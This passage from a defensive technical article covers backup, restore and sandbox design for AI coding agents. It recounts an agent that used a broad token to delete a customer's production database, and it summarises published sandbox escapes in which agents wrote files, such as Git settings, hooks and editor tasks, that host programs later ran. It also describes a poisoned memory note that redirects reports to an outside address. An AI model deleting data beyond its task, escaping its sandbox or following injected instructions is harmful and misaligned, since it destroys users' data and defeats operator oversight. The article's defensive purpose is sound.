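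Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but it immediately deleted volumes when the request came through its programming interface (API).

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane created it to manage web domains, and he says Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace or project, but he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to pick. As he describes them, these narrower tokens limit where they can be used but not what they can do there. Crane's complaint is therefore partly right, because a token for managing the production project's domains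 could probably have deleted the production volume too.

Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps its own "disaster backups" at another site. Railway therefore still had a copy that the token couldn't delete.

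Customers can't count on this kind of recovery. Another Railway user lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the user that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the help PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the case was very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a safeguard for that.

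Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and also delays deleting the backups. The delay would have been long enough for Crane, who contacted the company within 10 minutes. It might not help someone whose agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening.

### What a backup needs

Most official advice on protecting backups concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks or destroys data so that criminals can demand payment. It also applies well to agents, because in both cases the danger comes from someone or something with valid credentials for the live system. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells organizations to keep offline, encrypted backups because many kinds of ransomware search for any backup they can reach. Unlike that ransomware, the PocketOS agent was looking for a token, not for backups.

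**Separate credentials.** The UK's Department for Education advises schools to use a separate login for cloud backups and to disconnect the backups when they aren't in use. *Offline backups in an online world*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a cloud copy can serve as an offline backup if the owner does both. In an agent sandbox, the backup system can log in to the database with its own read-only account and copy the data out, so the guest needs no backup credential. The credential proxy shouldn't have one either, because a guest that can't read a secret can still delete backups if the proxy will add that secret to a deletion request.

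NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests that the backup service refuse destructive requests from every customer account, including those of administrators and automated tools. The customer would have to authorize any exception through a separate channel agreed in advance. For agent sandboxes, the service should also refuse such requests from the control plane. The control plane needs the right to delete guests, but deleting a guest or its disk should never delete the backups too, the way it did with the copies Crane could see.

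The NCSC's strictest option is to block all changes to a backup until a date set in advance. Delaying each deletion or keeping deleted copies in a separate area for a while also helps, but only if the customer notices the deletion in time. The NCSC therefore wants alerts for mass deletions, stopped backups and changes to the retention period, sent by a route that still works if the customer's own systems are down. It also wants the encryption keys protected, since a backup is useless without its key. However, if personal data or a password gets into a locked backup by mistake, it stays there until the lock expires.

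**Tested restores.** CISA and the NCSC tell owners to practise restoring backups regularly. The PocketOS case suggests that these tests should assume the volume and everything attached to it are gone. Such a test would have shown that the newest remaining copy was three months old. An ordinary test on the day before the deletion would probably have succeeded, because the recent backups were still attached to the volume. Railway's *Backups* says that customers can restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so they can't use these backups to practise recovery elsewhere.

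The owner also needs a way to access the backups. The NCSC warns that an attacker can lock a customer out by disabling all of their accounts, without deleting anything, and recommends a separate account or a passphrase kept on paper.

### Keeping copies longer than detection takes

People usually notice a deleted database quickly. If an agent or intruder quietly changes data, people may not notice for weeks, and every backup made in the meantime contains the change.

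Suppose an operator backs up customer records every night and keeps each copy for 7 days. A hostile agent alters some of the records on 1 June, and nobody notices until 12 June. By then the oldest remaining copy dates from 5 June, so every copy contains the altered records. The last clean copy, from the night of 31 May, expired on 7 June.

To be sure of having a clean copy, the operator needs:

Retention ≥ time to detection + time to respond + interval between copies

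The interval matters because the last clean copy may be almost one interval old when the tampering happens. If the operator needs two days to investigate before restoring, the minimum here is 11 + 2 + 1 = 14 days. An operator can remove the response time from the sum by suspending all expiry as soon as anyone suspects tampering.

The next table applies the rule to Railway's schedules and to a policy that the NCSC gives as an example, ignoring response time:

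| Schedule | A clean copy is certain if detection takes at most | Age of the newest clean copy if detection takes 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, kept 7 days (the example above) | 6 days | None left |
| Railway daily, kept 6 days | 5 days | None left |
| Railway weekly, kept 27 days | 20 days | 11–18 days |
| Railway monthly, kept 89 days | 59 days | 11–41 days |
| NCSC example: daily, kept a month | About 29 days | 11–12 days |
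| NCSC example: monthly, kept a year | About 11 months | 11–41 days |

Frequent copies reduce how much work the operator loses, and long retention helps when a problem is detected late, so it makes sense to combine backup schedules. Railway lets customers choose several at once. The time to detection is hard to predict. OpenAI's agents had been misusing its package service for about eight weeks before the company stopped them, so daily copies kept for a month would all have been made after the misuse began.

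Keeping copies for longer can take little extra storage, because many systems store only what changed since the previous copy. For a 100 GB database in which 2 GB change every day, 7 daily copies take about 112 GB and 30 take about 158 GB. However, these copies share their unchanged data, so damage to that data affects all of them, and the operator still needs at least one complete copy elsewhere.

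The NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a set period instead of keeping a set number of them. If a system keeps only the last seven copies, an intruder who can trigger backups could replace them all with corrupted ones in an afternoon.

### Restoring data without restoring the intruder

A data backup contains files or database records. A machine snapshot contains the whole disk, including the operating system, installed programs and their settings, and sometimes memory. A snapshot is quicker to restore, but if it dates from after the intrusion, it brings back whatever the intruder installed. Even a snapshot from before the intrusion brings back the flaw that let the intruder in.

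CISA's *Steps to Safeguard Against Ransomware Attacks* (2019) advises victims to restore "a stronger system than the one lost", with every update installed. For an agent sandbox, that means building a new guest from a clean, patched image, issuing new tokens, and then copying in data from before the tampering. CISA's current ransomware guide tells organizations to maintain such images in advance.

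The data may still contain executable code. A code repository consists largely of programs, and a database can store procedures that run automatically. The operator should therefore restore a repository to the last version that a person reviewed, rather than to the latest backup.

The way a product restores data also affects what the owner loses. Replit's rollback, as quoted by The Stack, returns the code, the database and the AI conversation to an earlier point together. This is convenient when the agent has just made a mistake, but after slow tampering it would also discard every legitimate change since that point. Railway restores a backup onto a new volume and keeps the old one, detached, so the customer can review the result before switching over. This suits slow tampering better, because the owner can check recent records on the old volume and copy the good ones to the new one.

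Snapshots are still useful in a sandbox. An operator who takes one after installing the project's packages, but before the agent reads any outside material, can start later guests from it and skip the setup. That snapshot is effectively a clean image if the packages were sound. A snapshot taken after a suspicious session is good evidence, but nobody should start it with a network connection.

### Project files that run on the host

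A developer who shares a project folder with the guest usually wants to keep the agent's changes, but some of the files in it can run automatically. Docker lists several kinds. Git hooks are small programs that run when a developer commits or pushes code. Build files run when the developer compiles or installs the project. An editor's task settings can start programs when someone opens the folder, and AI tools have settings that define startup commands.

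*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, reports seven ways past the sandboxes of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file in the project that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or acted on. The files were part of a Python installation, Git's settings, an AI tool's hook settings and an editor's task list. The agent had permission to write all of them, and each sandbox enforced its rules correctly.

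The other three findings involved weak rules rather than project files. A Mac sandbox allowed everything it didn't explicitly forbid, and a list of safe commands restricted commands by name but not by their options. The third was that agents could reach the host's Docker service.

Cohen and colleagues list fixes for five of the seven. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, since an attacker would first have to trick the user or get a malicious repository trusted. That argument about likelihood is reasonable, although developers do give agents unfamiliar repositories to work on. Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that monitors this handover between agents and trusted programs, but the published advisories and vendors' fixes support most of its findings. The findings don't show how often real attackers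 use these routes.

A microVM with its own Docker Engine should block the routes through the Mac's system services and the host's Docker service. It wouldn't by itself stop the four routes that use project files, because the same editor would still read the same files from a shared folder. Protection against those four depends on how safely the developer's tools handle the files in that folder.

Cohen and colleagues want tools to require explicit approval when an agent creates or changes anything that runs automatically on the host. NVIDIA's Red Team would block changes to agents' configuration files even with approval. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so NVIDIA's rule is safer for hooks, editor tasks and AI settings, which an agent rarely needs to change. NVIDIA adds that a poisoned hook in a repository can affect everyone who clones it.

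Build files are harder to protect because the agent has to change them as part of its job. The practical answer is to let the agent edit them but to build and test the project only inside a guest until someone has reviewed the changes. Blocking files by name is unreliable because settings can be stored under unexpected names, as the Git settings were in one of the Cursor findings.

### Direct mounts and private clones

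Docker compares the agent's output to a pull request, a proposed change to a project, from an untrusted contributor. The user should review it before trusting it on the host. How easy that is depends on how the agent receives the code. Besides the three arrangements already described, Docker's *Workflow patterns* covers a fourth, the host worktree, a second working folder for the same repository:

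| Arrangement | When changes reach the host | Can the agent change the host's Git hooks? | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | Immediately | Yes | Before opening the folder in an editor, building or using Git |
| Host worktree | Immediately, in a separate folder | Not directly, because the main repository isn't shared | Before opening that folder in an editor, building or using Git |
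| Clone mode | When the user fetches them; working files change only on a merge or checkout | No | Before checking out or merging the branch |
| Mountless | When the user fetches a branch the agent has pushed | No | Before checking out or merging, and ideally before automated jobs run |

With a direct mount, an editor that is already open may react to a new file before the developer has reviewed it. Developers usually review changes in Git, which doesn't list changes to hooks, so Docker tells users to check those separately.

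Docker says direct mounts can also expose files outside the project through hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so if a file in the project is a hard link to one elsewhere on the computer, the agent can read and change that file too. Docker's file rules don't prevent this because they check only the path inside the project.

Clone mode avoids most of these problems. The user fetches the agent's branch as if from a stranger's repository. Git doesn't transfer hooks in a fetch, and the user can read all other changes as a diff before accepting them. Several agents can also work on one repository without interfering with each other. The user can no longer watch edits appear in their own folder, but this seems a minor loss when the agent has read outside material.

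Cloning doesn't make the branch safe to run. If the developer checks it out and opens it in an editor, the editor may run tasks defined in the branch, so it is better to read the changes in a browser or inside a guest. Many projects also have a build service that runs as soon as anyone pushes a branch, using instructions stored in that branch. An agent that can push can therefore run code on that service before the review, possibly with access to the project's deployment passwords. The operator should make these jobs wait for approval or run them without secrets.

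A host worktree contains a small file that tells Git where the main repository is. The agent can write to this file's folder, so a careful user would check that the file hasn't changed before running Git in the worktree.

Anthropic says Cowork offers finer-grained permissions for shared folders, including a mode in which the agent can write but not delete. That mode would prevent some accidents, but it presumably still lets an agent overwrite a file with empty content, so it doesn't replace a backup.

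### Skills that many sandboxes share

Deleting one guest is not enough if other guests load files that it changed. Docker's *Share agent skills* describes an experimental store of agent skills that is kept on the host, outlasts every sandbox and, by default, is available to each new sandbox with a supported agent.

By default, agents can only read the shared skills store. But if the user gives even one sandbox write access, an intruder in that sandbox can alter skills that all the others load, including those with read-only access. According to Docker's command reference, an edit to an existing skill takes effect immediately in running sandboxes. Suppose ten sandboxes share the store, and one with write access is compromised and used to alter a skill. Even if the user deletes that sandbox within an hour, the other nine keep the altered skill, and so does every sandbox created afterwards.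 Docker acknowledges that sandboxes sharing the store are "in the same trust boundary".

A modified skill doesn't run on the host by itself, so the damage is limited to the guests unless one of them can escape its sandbox some other way. The user can clear the store with a reset and reinstall the skills from their original source.

Docker sets a sandbox's access to the skills store when it creates the sandbox, and later upgrades or new defaults don't change it. One diagram in Docker's security documentation still shows write access as the default, which may be left over from an earlier version. Anyone with an old sandbox should therefore check its access mode and recreate the sandbox if necessary. Very few jobs require an agent to rewrite other agents' skills, so a team can keep the store read-only in every sandbox and have a person review new skills and add them from the host.

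### Persistent agent memory

An agent's memory is harder to protect because the agent has to be able to write to it. Many agents keep notes between sessions about a project's conventions, past mistakes or the user's preferences. Anthropic lists several places where such text persists, including a product's built-in memory, instruction files in the project and the working folders of scheduled agents. An injected instruction that gets into any of them is loaded each time the agent starts.

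Suppose an agent reads a poisoned web page on Monday and saves a note that all test reports should also go to an outside address. The operator deletes the guest that evening. On Tuesday, the agent starts in a new guest built from a clean image, loads the same notes and follows the instruction. The rebuild worked correctly, but the attack survived because the note was stored outside the guest. A malware scanner would have had little to detect, since the note was ordinary text.

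Anthropic expects operators to rely more on classifiers that check this text when a session starts. These classifiers will miss some attacks, and a harmful note can look much like a useful one. Egress control would still block the outside address in this example, even if the agent followed the notes.

An operator can also limit how far a bad note spreads by keeping a separate memory for each project and discarding it when the project ends. Agents that regularly read material from strangers could start with no memory at all, though they would have to repeat some work. For other agents, the control plane can store every version of the notes outside the guest and record which session made each change. If a session later proves hostile, the operator can remove its changes and check the notes of any session that read them. The retention rule for backups applies here too, but notes are usually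 small, so a year of versions takes up very little storage.
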